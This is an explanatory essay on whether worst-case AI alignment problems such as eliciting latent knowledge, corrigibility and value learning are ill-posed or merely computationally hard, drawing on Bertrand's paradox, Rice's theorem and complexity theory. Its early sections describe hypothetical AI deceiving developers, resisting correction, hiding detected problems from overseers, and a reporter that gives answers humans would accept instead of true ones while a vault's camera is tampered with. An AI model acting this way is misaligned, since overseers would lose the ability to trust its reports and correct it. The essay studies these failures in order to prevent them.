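# Ill-Posed or Computationally Hard: Two Diagnoses of Worst-Case Alignment Problems

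## Worst-case alignment problems and what counts as solving one

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that do what their developers and users intend. Most work in the field is experimental. Researchers train a model, look for bad behaviour and change the training. Researchers in a smaller, theoretical branch look for methods that would work on any model the training might produce, including models that nobody has built yet. The problems they study are called worst-case alignment problems. The best-known ones remain open, and people who doubt that anyone will ever solve them may have two different reasons. They may think that a problem is ill-posed, because it requires finding something, such as a person's "true values", for which no settled standard of success exists. Or they may think that the problem is well defined, but that solving it would take more computation than anyone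 could ever perform. Faster computers might help with the second kind of problem, but not with an ill-posed one.

### The worst-case standard

Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described the worst-case approach in *My research methodology* (2021). The failure he most wants to exclude is "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether a particular training method leads there usually depends on facts that nobody knows in advance, such as what neural networks learn, how they generalise to new situations and how this changes as they grow. Christiano therefore avoids relying on assumptions about those facts. He rejects a method if anyone can tell a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned model, even if most models would turn out well. The method must also be competitive,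 meaning that it requires little more computation than training the same system without it, because developers who used a method requiring much more would fall behind those who skipped it.

Theoretical computer scientists apply a similar standard when they judge an algorithm by the input on which it runs slowest. Christiano concedes that a computer scientist can write out the troublesome input in full, whereas nobody can fully specify a story about an AI acting in the world. Christiano calls the imprecision of the problem statement a big reason to be more sceptical about alignment than about other theoretical problems. In reply, Christiano draws an analogy with modern cryptography, which began with informal stories about how somebody might learn something about a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security. On this view, researchers are still working towards a precise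 problem that underlies the vague one. The dispute about ill-posed problems is largely about whether this hope is justified.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) defends this severe standard on practical grounds. A strategy that works for human-level AI may fail soon after AI passes that level, before anyone can develop another. Arguing on paper is also faster than running experiments, since a single story about how methods could fail can rule out a whole family of them in an afternoon. However, the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that this approach may miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models.

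A method can fail in the worst case and still work on every system that anyone builds. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano guesses there is a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Otherwise, they could in principle suffice, although Christiano adds that developers might still apply them too poorly to prevent disaster. Proving that some worst-case problem has no solution would therefore not show that AI will go wrong.

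### The builder-breaker game

The most fully worked example is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including facts its overseers cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu introduce it with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, where an AI operates many actuators to protect a diamond from thieves. The AI uses a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions that lead to a good-looking one. Many of these sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond in an empty room, and the video would still look perfect. Yet the predictor could hardly forecast that video without representing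 the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Solving ELK means finding a way to get that information out, so that people who ask whether the diamond is still there receive a true answer.

Christiano and colleagues approach the problem as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a possible model on which it fails. The builder first adds a second output to the predictor, a "reporter" that answers questions in ordinary language. People train the reporter on simple scenes, where they are sure what happened, and hope that it will also answer honestly about scenes they cannot follow. The breaker then describes a reporter that has learned to give whatever answer a human watching the video would give. The viewer is right about the simple scenes, so this reporter (the human simulator) scores exactly as well in training as one that translates the predictor's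 inferences (the direct translator). But when tampering is clever enough to fool the viewer, the human simulator gives the viewer's wrong answer. The training method does not rule this out, so the builder has to start again.

The breaker's story has to be consistent with itself and with known facts about the world, but the breaker does not have to show that the bad model is likely. The builder can ask for more details to look for an inconsistency, and sometimes finds one. In one story from *My research methodology*, an AI predicts events by simulating physics at a very low level. This turned out to be impossible, because the computer running the simulation would have to be part of what it simulated. Christiano then rewrote the story with an AI that reasons more crudely, using concepts unlike human ones, and the original difficulty came back.

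For a bad answer to count against a method in the ELK version of the game, the breaker must also show that the model understands the question, that the answer is unambiguously wrong, and that the model knows it is wrong. A reporter that says the diamond is still in the room after a thief has taken it meets all three conditions. Christiano and colleagues exclude debatable answers about borderline cases from the game.

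In this game, let *T* be a training method that stays within the budget, and let *M* be a model that *T* might plausibly produce.

- The problem is solvable if there is some *T* such that every *M* meets the standard of success.
- The problem is unsolvable if, for every *T*, there is some *M* that does not meet it.

A breaker who has beaten every method proposed so far has thus shown only that the problem is unsolved, since somebody may think of another method. To show that the problem is unsolvable, the breaker would need one argument that covers all methods within the budget, including those not yet invented. Christiano would welcome even a convincing story to that effect as a second kind of victory, because it would reveal where the fundamental difficulty lies.

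Christiano hopes for at most a convincing argument that the builder's method is safe, rather than a literal proof, followed by some years in which people try and fail to find a plausible way for the method to go wrong. The method would then still need a great deal of practical work. In 2021 Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that survives the game at 25 to 50 percent, and the chance that worst-case ELK has a solution at perhaps 50 percent.

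Hilton (2024), in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, describes ARC as still using a builder-breaker method, with worst-case assumptions wherever an algorithm's success at larger scale depends on unknown facts about how AI systems behave. ARC's current plan is to explain how trained networks produce their behaviour and use those explanations to predict how a network will act in new situations. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives this plan about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes the researchers' labour obsolete. This estimate does not replace the earlier ones, because it is about whether one research plan will succeed by a deadline, and a problem can have a solution that nobody finds in time.

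### The parts of a problem

A problem here consists of the inputs the solver may use, the standard of success, and the budget of resources, above all computation. The definition of solvability above includes the standard and the budget explicitly, and the inputs only implicitly.

The formal statement of ELK fits this picture. The solver receives a model's architecture, a loss function (the score that training tries to make small) and the optimisation algorithm used for training. The solver must then produce a modified architecture that can also answer questions, and a modified training procedure that uses a similar amount of computation. The resulting model must run about as fast as the original, do the original job about as well and, above all, never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer. Speed and performance can be measured, but the last requirement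 depends on the word "knows", which Christiano and colleagues do not formally define. They list informal signs of knowledge and leave the final decision to human judgement.

People may call a problem unsolvable because of a fault in any part of it. For example, if neither the camera footage nor the predictor's internal calculations contained any trace of the theft, the diamond would still be in some definite place, but no method could recover the answer from those inputs. We would need more evidence.

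The standard can be faulty in more than one way. Its requirements may be impossible to satisfy together, as when a vault must open for everyone who knocks and also keep out thieves who knock. The owner then has to give up one of the requirements. Or the standard may leave success undefined, in which case the owner has to supply a definition before anyone can tell a good vault from a bad one.

The computation budget is the obstacle when a method would work but needs too much computation. Christiano and colleagues consider using AI assistants to teach people everything the predictor has learned, so that people could label even the difficult scenes correctly. They answer that training such assistants might take far more computation than training the SmartVault's AI did. In that case the method would not be competitive, whether or not the teaching worked. An opponent who raises this objection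 is not disputing what "the diamond is in the room" means.

Two other alignment problems raise the same questions about inputs, standards and budgets.

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction, modification or shutdown by its overseers and not to undermine them. Christiano explains in *Returning to ARC* how ordinary training might work against it. Developers penalise a model for the bad behaviour they notice. If the model learns to avoid the penalty instead of the behaviour, it has an incentive to stop people from detecting the problem and reasserting control. A worst-case solution would be a training method that never gives a model this incentive, however the model works internally.

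Value learning means inferring what a person values from behaviour, statements or other evidence, so that an AI can act on it. The evidence is plentiful but hard to interpret, because people say one thing and choose another, and may later regret both. Christiano and colleagues deliberately leave the complexity and possible incoherence of human values out of ELK. They hope that an AI can keep people safe and so give them time to work out for themselves what they want.

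### A satisfiability puzzle and a choice of fridge

The difference between a hard problem and an undefined one came up in a discussion of Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues there that people will get poor results if they delegate alignment research to AI, because they do not understand what they want well enough to check the work. One commenter gave buying a fridge as an everyday example of a problem whose solutions are hard to check. The LessWrong forum user rif a. saurous replied that people in the debate were confusing two senses of "problem", and compared the fridge example with a puzzle from computer science.

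The puzzle concerns satisfiability. It starts from a formula whose variables can each be true or false, for example:

(*A* or *B*) and (not *A* or *C*) and (not *B* or not *C*)

The basic question is whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. Here, making *A* true, *B* false and *C* true does. The harder version that saurous uses is how many such choices there are. With three variables there are only eight combinations, and two of them work. Trying every combination and counting the successes gives the right answer for a formula of any size. But with 100 variables there are about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations, and a computer that tested a billion of them every second would need some 40 trillion years. Better algorithms are much faster on many formulas. Nobody has proved that no algorithm can settle every formula without the work growing explosively, but almost everyone who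 has studied satisfiability thinks so, according to a textbook passage that appears at Aaronson's *Introducing some British people to P vs. NP*.

Anyone can quickly check whether a given choice of values satisfies a large formula. The counting version asks how many choices satisfy it, and experts believe that even checking a proposed count, such as 4,812,077, is hard in general. The count is still either right or wrong, because trying every choice of values would settle it. A problem can therefore be well defined even when nobody can find the answer or recognise it.

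Suppose that a shopper wants the fridge that is best by the shopper's own long-term values, and the shop stocks perhaps fifty. If the shopper could write down a quick-to-calculate function *f* that scored each fridge, they could easily score all fifty and buy the one with the highest score. But, as saurous points out, nobody can describe any computational process, however slow, that would find the best fridge. The comment that introduced the fridge example went further, arguing that even a perfect simulation of the shopper, down to the quantum level, would not help, because the shopper would not know what to look for in it. People's long-term values differ from both the values they state and the preferences their choices reveal. A mathematical proof that one fridge was best would not help either, because the shopper could not tell whether its assumptions about those long-term values were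 correct.

This shows that more computation is the wrong remedy for the shopper, but it does not prove that the question has no answer. Some fact about the shopper may make one fridge the best, even if people lack the words or the theory to state it. Or "long-term values" may refer to several things that favour different fridges, with no fact to decide between them. The shopper cannot tell these two situations apart, because in both the shopper has no *f* to write down.

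It isn't obvious at the outset whether an alignment problem lacks a fast enough algorithm or a statement of what the algorithm should achieve, and the answer may differ between parts of the same problem. A diamond's location seems as definite as the number of solutions to a formula, but ELK also depends on what it means for a model to "know" something. Value learning resembles the fridge example on a larger scale, and corrigibility depends on what it means to undermine a correction.

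## Problems without a settled standard of success

The shopper looking for the best fridge had no standard to apply. A problem is well defined if a settled standard determines whether each proposed solution succeeds, even if nobody can work out the answer. It is ill-posed if it has no such standard, which can happen in three ways.

People may be able to recognise some successes and some failures even though nobody has stated the standard that separates them. For example, a shopper may expect to know the right fridge on seeing it but be unable to say what would make it right.

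A question may have rival standards of success, each based on a reasonable reading of it. For example, the largest country in the world is Russia by area and India by population, and further study of the two countries will not settle which meaning of "largest" is intended.

A problem can also lack a settled standard of success because its key term refers to nothing. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that supposedly escaped from fuel as it burned. A chemist who asked how much phlogiston a kilogram of charcoal contained was relying on the substance to settle the answer, but it did not exist. The problem of finding the largest prime number, by contrast, is well defined but has no solution. "Largest prime" has an exact definition, and Euclid proved that no number meets it, so every proposed answer is definitely wrong.

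When nobody has stated a standard of success for a problem, people have not finished working out what they mean. With more work, they may find one standard, find several competing ones, or discover that the term refers to nothing. The lack of a definition does not show which of these will happen.

### Bertrand's paradox

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand devised the classic example of rival standards in the 1880s. An equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle of radius 1 has sides of length √3, or about 1.73. If we draw a chord (a straight line joining two points of the circle) at random, what is the probability that it is longer than a side of the triangle?

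The sides of the triangle lie at a distance of 1/2 from the centre, and chords get longer as they pass closer to the centre. So a chord is longer than a side exactly when it passes within 1/2 of the centre. Bertrand gave three ways to find the probability that a chord does this.

- Pick two points at random on the circumference and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first point. The three corners divide the circumference into equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if the second point falls on the arc opposite the first. The probability is 1/3.
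- Pick a radius, pick a point at random along it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is long enough if the point lies on the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
- Pick a point at random inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is long enough if the point falls inside a smaller circle of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

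All three calculations are correct. Each uses the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when nobody has a reason to favour one over another, but each applies it to a different quantity. *Thou shalt not say "at random" in vain* (2018) traces the paradox to the fact that "at random" usually means "spread evenly", and chords spread evenly in one set of coordinates are bunched together in another. The table gives the probability that a chord passes within any distance *t* of the centre, and the results for two particular lengths.

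| What the method spreads evenly | Passes within *t* of the centre | Longer than the triangle's side (*t* = 1/2) | Longer than the radius (*t* = √3/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoints, around the circumference | (2/π) arcsin *t* | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Distances, along a radius | *t* | 1/2 | about 0.87 |
| Midpoints, over the area of the circle | *t*² | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Simulation cannot settle which row is correct. The programmer must first decide how the code will draw a random chord, and that decision determines whether the result will be near 0.33, 0.5 or 0.25. Running the program for longer only makes the estimate of that value more precise.

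Bertrand's paradox does not seem to depend on a circle having infinitely many chords. In *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox*, Churchill and Williams (2026) worked with finite sets of chords and gave every chord in a set the same probability. As the sets grow, the answers still approach 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, depending on how the sets are built. Equal probability settles what "random" means within a set, but the choice of which chords to include remains open.

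### Attempts to find the one right answer

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that Bertrand had overlooked information in his own question. In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) noted that Bertrand does not give the circle's size or position, and concluded that shrinking or moving the circle should not change the answer. Jaynes imagined a person throwing long straws at the circle from far away. For thrown straws, only the even spread of distances meets this requirement, so the answer is 1/2, and Jaynes reported an experimental result consistent with it.

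Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, showed that the same principle also yields Bertrand's other two answers if the chords come from a different procedure. If thrown darts mark the midpoints of the chords, the principle gives 1/4. If a spinner picks one end of the chord and then its direction, the principle gives 1/3. Jaynes had found the right answer for straws, but Bertrand's question does not specify how the chords are produced.

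A more ambitious idea is to average over all the ways of drawing a chord. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox*, argued that the question has a unique answer once we state unambiguously what is being drawn and apply the principle of indifference where the randomness really arises. *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (2026) defends this approach against an objection from the philosopher Nicholas Shackel. There are infinitely many ways to weight the methods of drawing a chord, none is obviously even-handed, and they give contradictory answers. Shackel concludes that the paradox recurs in the choice of weights, and that a principle for choosing them would only push it up another level.

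Shackel's *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007) argues that there are exactly two strategies for resolving the paradox. One can distinguish several questions in Bertrand's wording and answer each separately, or one can supply what is missing so that the original question has a single answer. Jaynes used the second strategy, treating the problem as having an unstated standard, but most later writers think it has rival standards. *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) calls the view that Bertrand's problem is not well posed "quite widely accepted", and adds that a probability exists only when somebody has specified how the experiment starts.

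### Sharpenings and borderline cases

The philosopher Kit Fine gave a general treatment of imprecise terms in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). A sharpening is one admissible way of making a vague term precise. On one sharpening, "the diamond is in the room" is true only if every part of the diamond is inside the walls, while on another, more than half is enough. If the diamond is on its pedestal, the sentence is clearly true because it is true on both sharpenings, and if a thief has sold the diamond abroad, it is clearly false because it is false on both. If the thief has pushed the diamond a third of the way out through a slot in the wall, the sharpenings disagree, and the case is borderline.

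On Fine's account, a statement is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and neither otherwise. A statement can therefore be true even if it contains a vague word. For example, "A random chord is more likely than not to be longer than the radius" is true on all three of Bertrand's methods, as the last column of the table shows, although the methods give different exact probabilities.

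This depends on which sharpenings are admissible, which people also rarely settle exactly. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) reads the principle of indifference as requiring only that rotating the circle leave the probabilities unchanged. It then proves that for any number between 0 and 1, some distribution of chords meets this requirement and gives that number as the answer to Bertrand's question. If all those distributions are admissible, a random chord is no longer clearly more likely than not to be longer than the radius, because one of them could make nearly every chord very short.

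Some philosophers reject Fine's account. Timothy Williamson argues that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can locate. On his view, there is a definite fact about whether the half-stolen diamond is in the room, but people lack the evidence to determine it.

### Hadamard's wider use of "ill-posed"

In mathematics, "ill-posed" covers more than a missing standard of success. The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced the idea of a well-posed problem in 1902. According to Almasy's *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2009), Hadamard at first required only that a solution exist for any data and be unique. He later stressed that the solution should also vary continuously with the data, and Richard Courant was the first to state all three conditions together. A problem that fails any of them is ill-posed in Hadamard's sense.

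Many problems are ill-posed even though everyone agrees on what would solve them. Bednarski and Roith (2025), in *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems*, use the example of recovering a quantity from its running total, such as a car's speed from the distance it has covered. If the distance measurements are never wrong by more than a millimetre, but the error oscillates a thousand times a second, the calculated speed can be wrong by about 6 metres per second. Faster oscillations increase this error without limit, so the third condition fails. Uniqueness fails in a method for imaging very small objects, where a detector records the intensity of scattered waves but not their phase. Moving the object sideways leaves the recorded pattern unchanged, so the pattern cannot show where the object was.

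Both examples have a right answer. The car had some speed and the object was somewhere, and a proposed answer is correct if it matches. The problems are well defined in the sense used here, but the evidence isn't good enough to solve them. Hadamard's conditions can be checked only after someone has written an equation linking the data to the answer, and nobody has written one for a person's "true values".

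The remedies differ as well. Mathematicians usually deal with an unstable problem by adding an assumption, for example that the car's speed did not change too abruptly. This claim about the car may be false. Someone who decides that "random" will mean evenly spread midpoints cannot be wrong in that way, because they are not claiming anything about any chord.

### Problems with a test and problems without one

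In *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956), McCarthy called a problem well-defined if there is a test for proposed solutions. The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps, but it may run forever on a wrong one. A machine can solve any such problem that has a solution by testing every candidate, switching between tests so that it never gets stuck on one. McCarthy compared this to looking for a proof by checking "all possible English essays". He and three colleagues had made the same point about trying all possible answers in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), which also called for a theory of how much calculation a problem needs.

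McCarthy's definition is narrower than the one used here because it requires a test that somebody can carry out. For example, it may be true that a certain program will run forever even though no finite test confirms it. McCarthy also accepted that some worthwhile problems are not well-defined. His example was a problem with more or less satisfactory answers, where nobody can decide in a reasonable time whether a given answer could be improved. That description fits the fridge, but also the search for the shortest route through a thousand cities, which has a definite best answer that is very hard to identify.

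The psychologist Walter Reitman studied problems that people solve without a complete test for a solution. *Heuristic Decision Procedures, Open Constraints and the Structure of Ill-Defined Problems* (Reitman, 1964) introduced the idea of an open constraint, a requirement that is only partly specified. For example, a composer starting a fugue has little more than the requirement that the result be a fugue. The other requirements appear during the work, as each decision about the theme or its development limits the next one.

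Goel (1992), in *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, compared recordings of three professional designers thinking aloud with transcripts of two students solving a puzzle. The students had to replace each letter with a digit so that DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, given that D is 5. Anyone can check the answer, which is 526485 + 197485 = 723970. Explicit deduction produced 41 percent of the students' statements but only 1.3 percent of the designers'. The designers decided for themselves when they had finished. They also tried to change the client's requirements to suit solutions they already knew, whereas a student who changed the rules of the puzzle would no longer be solving it. Five people are too few to support the exact percentages, but the different attitude to the rules is what one would expect if only the puzzle came with a complete standard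 of success.

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, denies that there is a sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. His six marks of a well-structured problem include a definite criterion for testing solutions, a mechanical way to apply it, and the condition that everything involved needs only "practicable amounts of computation". Chess fails this last condition. Simon accepts that the best move is well defined in principle, but no player can calculate it, so players maximise a rough estimate of a position's value. He therefore counts a whole game of chess as ill-structured, along with the design of a house.

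Grouping ill-posed problems with computationally hard ones makes sense for someone building a problem-solver, since the solver needs a substitute goal in both cases. But the two difficulties call for different remedies. More computation would bring a chess player closer to the best move, but it would not help an architect determine whether the client should prefer a large kitchen to a large garden.

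Simon's account of how architects design a house shows one way to supply an unstated standard. The architect divides the house into parts until each part has a test. The heating system, for example, must keep the rooms at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is 5 below zero outside. Simon found the same pattern in an official's description of how the British navy designed battleships, with some fourteen departments each handling a fairly definite part. He also observed that the order of work affects the result, since an architect who starts with the façade ends up with a different house from one who starts with the floor plan. If the standard had existed from the start, different orders of work should have led to houses that met it equally well, so the architect and client were partly creating it as they went along.

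### Notions that turned out to have an exact definition

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word explication for replacing a vague notion with an exact one. Zoologists did this when they replaced the everyday notion of a fish, which once included whales, with a narrower one. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap required the new notion to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful in leading to general laws, and as simple as the other requirements allow. He thought an explication could be more or less satisfactory, but not strictly right or wrong, because the old notion is too vague to settle the matter. An exact explication can still be useless. Almasy opens with the statistician John Tukey's remark that an approximate answer to the right question, even if that question is vague, is far better than an exact answer to the wrong one.

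The best-known success is the notion of an effectively calculable function, one whose values a person could work out by following fixed rules without any insight. Mathematicians had recognised clear cases since antiquity, such as Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. They managed without a definition until 1928, when David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure to decide whether any given statement of formal logic is valid. Anyone who found such a procedure could have shown it to other mathematicians without defining the notion. But to prove that none exists, a mathematician had to rule out all possible procedures, and so had to know exactly what counts as one. Similarly, a breaker who wants to prove that an alignment problem is unsolvable needs to know exactly what counts as a solution.

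Alan Turing gave a definition in 1936 by considering what a person calculating with pencil and paper can do. The person can distinguish only finitely many symbols, can be in only finitely many states of mind, and can read and change only a small part of the page at each step. Turing described a simple machine with the same limits and proved that no such machine solves Hilbert and Ackermann's problem. Alonzo Church had reached the same conclusion shortly before, using a definition that looked entirely different. The two definitions pick out exactly the same functions, as do others that mathematicians proposed independently.

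Biologists have not settled on a definition of a species, and have proposed more than twenty. One of the most familiar groups together organisms that can interbreed, but it cannot be applied to bacteria, which reproduce by dividing. Definitions based on ancestry cover bacteria, but can place populations that interbreed in separate species. Biologists choose a definition according to what they are studying, and few expect to agree on a single one.

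How proposed definitions fail or agree can help predict whether a notion will get a single accepted definition, as "effectively calculable" did and "species" did not. The lack of a definition is no guide, since calculability went without one for over two thousand years. If each proposal gets some clear case wrong, people may not have found the right one yet. If several proposals get every clear case right but disagree elsewhere, as Bertrand's three methods do, the notion probably has rival standards. If proposals that start from different ideas keep agreeing, even on cases nobody had considered, they are probably describing the same thing.

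Even agreement between definitions is not conclusive. By 1935 Church knew that his definition matched another one, but the logician Kurt Gödel was not persuaded, since two definitions can share a mistake. Turing's argument did persuade Gödel, because it started from what a person does when calculating and explained why the definition should have its limits. No such argument is available for a definition of a random chord until somebody says what the chords are for.

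Wide agreement on how to use a word is even weaker evidence, because the word may still refer to nothing. Chemists confidently used the word "phlogiston" for most of a century. The warning sign was that phlogiston needed properties that were hard to reconcile. Metals get heavier when they burn, so if they were losing phlogiston, it had to have negative weight, as some of its defenders proposed.

Cryptography, which Christiano offers as a model for alignment, has not settled on a single definition of security. In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined secure encryption in two ways. One definition requires that an encrypted message not help an eavesdropper work out anything about the original. The other requires that the eavesdropper be unable to tell which of two known messages has been encrypted. The definitions proved equivalent, much as Turing's and Church's definitions of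 computability had. But some attackers can also trick the key's owner into decrypting other messages, and a system that is secure against eavesdroppers may fail against these attackers. Cryptographers therefore use several exact definitions, and whether a system is secure has a definite answer only once someone has specified what the attacker can do.

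## Well-defined problems that still cannot be solved

Cryptographers can define security exactly and still be unable to find a scheme that meets the definition. A problem with an exact standard may have conflicting requirements, or the permitted evidence may not be enough to determine the answer. There may be no algorithm that solves it, or only algorithms that are far too slow. Even a method that finishes in reasonable time may need more resources than the budget allows.

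### Five obstacles, with an example of each

Suppose three guards have to sleep in two rooms, and no two may share. There are eight ways to assign the rooms, and each puts at least two guards together. The demands are clear, but they conflict. The owner has to build a third room or let one pair share.

Suppose two sealed boxes weigh 10 kilograms together, and we want to know the weight of the left one. It has a definite weight, but boxes of 3 and 7 kilograms would give the same reading as boxes of 4 and 6. The answer is underdetermined, and no amount of calculation will change that, although weighing the left box on its own would. We can prove that evidence is missing by describing two situations that produce the same evidence but have different answers.

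Some problems have a definite answer in every case, but no algorithm finds it in all of them. The best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of determining, for any program and any input, whether the program would eventually stop. Suppose an algorithm *H* could do this. We could then write a program *D* that takes the text of a program, uses *H* to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. When *D* is given its own text, it runs forever if *H* predicts that it will stop, and stops if *H* predicts that it will run forever. *H* is wrong either way, so no such algorithm exists, and the halting problem is undecidable.

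Undecidability applies only to infinite families of questions. For a single program and input, the answer is either yes or no. One trivial algorithm always answers yes and another always answers no, so one of them is correct, even if nobody knows which.

The satisfiability puzzle is decidable, because trying every combination of values always gives an answer. But each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations, so 100 variables have 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more variables in the same time. The problem is intractable if no better method exists for the hardest formulas.

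Finally, if developers could reliably detect deception by training twenty copies of a model and comparing them, the check would be feasible but would make training about twenty times as expensive, so it would not be competitive. Cheaper computers would not help, because they would make ordinary training cheaper too. A law requiring every developer to run the check might help, even without a better algorithm. The limiting resource can also be something other than computation. Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* proves that when enough agents, including people, must roughly agree on their objectives, they face a communication burden that no amount of computing power removes.

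### Rice's theorem

Overseers want to know whether a program could ever do something harmful, such as opening a vault for a thief. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can answer such questions for every program. His theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program does, provided that some programs have the property and others don't.

Take the property of never opening the vault, and suppose that somebody had a checker that was right about every program. We could use it to solve the halting problem. Given a program *M* and an input *w*, we write a new program *N* that does the following, whatever input it receives:

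1. It runs *M* on *w*, blocking any commands that *M* sends to the vault.
2. If that run ever ends, it opens the vault.

If *M* runs forever on *w*, *N* never reaches the second step and the vault stays shut. If *M* stops, *N* opens the vault. The checker would therefore approve *N* exactly when *M* runs forever, so we could find out whether *M* stops by giving the checker *N*'s text, without running *N*. No algorithm can do that for every *M* and *w*, so the checker cannot exist.

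The same construction works for other properties. Suppose a program that runs forever and does nothing lacks the property. We pick some program *Q* that has it, and make *N* run *M* on *w* and then behave exactly like *Q*. Then *N* has the property if *M* stops and lacks it otherwise. If the do-nothing program has the property, we instead pick a *Q* that lacks it.

Rice's theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than a thousand lines. It also allows a checker that is right about many programs and answers "don't know" about the rest. Even in the general vault problem, a tester who tries all the inputs, switching between runs, will eventually catch any program that opens the vault. But no procedure can confirm every safe program. Computer scientists call problems with this pattern co-RE, and the hardest of them co-RE-complete. McCarthy's well-defined problems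 have the opposite pattern, since a test can confirm every correct solution.

The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> states, so a program running on it without further input either stops within that many steps or returns to an earlier state and repeats forever. Given enough time, one could always find out which. But 1,000 bits allow about 10<sup>301</sup> states, so on real machines the obstacle is intractability rather than undecidability.

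### NP-hardness and PSPACE-hardness

In complexity theory, an algorithm counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as the square or the cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a fast algorithm, and NP is the class in which every "yes" has a proof that a fast algorithm can check. Satisfiability is in NP because a choice of values that makes the formula true is such a proof. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

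Researchers usually show that a problem is NP-hard by translating formulas into it. This can be done with feed-forward neural networks, which pass their input once through a fixed series of layers. Many consist of ReLU units, which add up weighted inputs and replace a negative total with zero. For the formula (*A* or *B*) and (not *A* or *C*) and (not *B* or not *C*), the network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A few units can output 1 for each true bracket and 0 for each false one. Another unit adds the three results and subtracts 2, which gives 1 only if all three brackets are true. Some extra units can rule out fractional inputs. If an output of 1 opens the vault, the network can open it exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast checker for all such networks would also solve satisfiability fast. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that a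 similar question is NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP, even for networks only four units wide.

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical hard example is a game version of satisfiability, in which two players take turns choosing the values of the variables. The first tries to make the formula true, the second tries to make it false, and the problem is to decide whether the first player can always win. Unlike in ordinary satisfiability, a single choice of values doesn't prove that the answer is yes, because the first player needs a reply to everything the opponent might do. A problem is PSPACE-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in PSPACE, which includes every problem in NP.

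Labels such as NP-hard describe the worst case. People can design Super Mario levels that encode logical formulas, so deciding whether a player can finish an arbitrary level is NP-hard. Algorithms still do well on many levels that people design for fun.

The labels also depend on P ≠ NP, which was still unproved in December 2026. Turing proved that no algorithm solves the halting problem, but satisfiability would have a fast algorithm if P turned out to equal NP. Anthropic and OpenAI had released proofs of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on the same day in November. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that this conjecture is about circuits that only add and multiply. It implies that no such circuit of polynomial size can calculate the permanent, a number defined from a square table of numbers much as the determinant is. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*,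 reported that the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade thinks P versus NP itself will need new methods.

Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that the computation required must grow exponentially. According to Aaronson, Anthropic's lower bound on circuit size for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential, while the best known circuits grow exponentially. The minimum size could lie anywhere between these bounds.

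### Recent theorems on verifying alignment

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, considers a verifier that either certifies an AI system as aligned or rejects it. A perfect verifier would never certify a misaligned system, never reject an aligned one, and run in time polynomial in the system's number of parameters. Agarwal argues that no verifier can do all three.

Agarwal argues in part that a verifier that is always right cannot be fast. For Turing-complete systems, which can carry out any computation, this follows from Rice's theorem, and the proof is sound. But Agarwal notes that deployed language models are not strictly Turing-complete, because their context and numerical precision are limited. For these models, Agarwal relies on a result about feed-forward ReLU networks that assumes P ≠ NP. Agarwal claims that it is NP-hard to verify any property that some of these networks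 have and others lack. This is too strong, because "outputs 1 when every input is 0" is such a property, and running the network once is enough to check it. The proof uses an earlier result about properties defined by linear inequalities, so it shows only that some properties are hard to verify.

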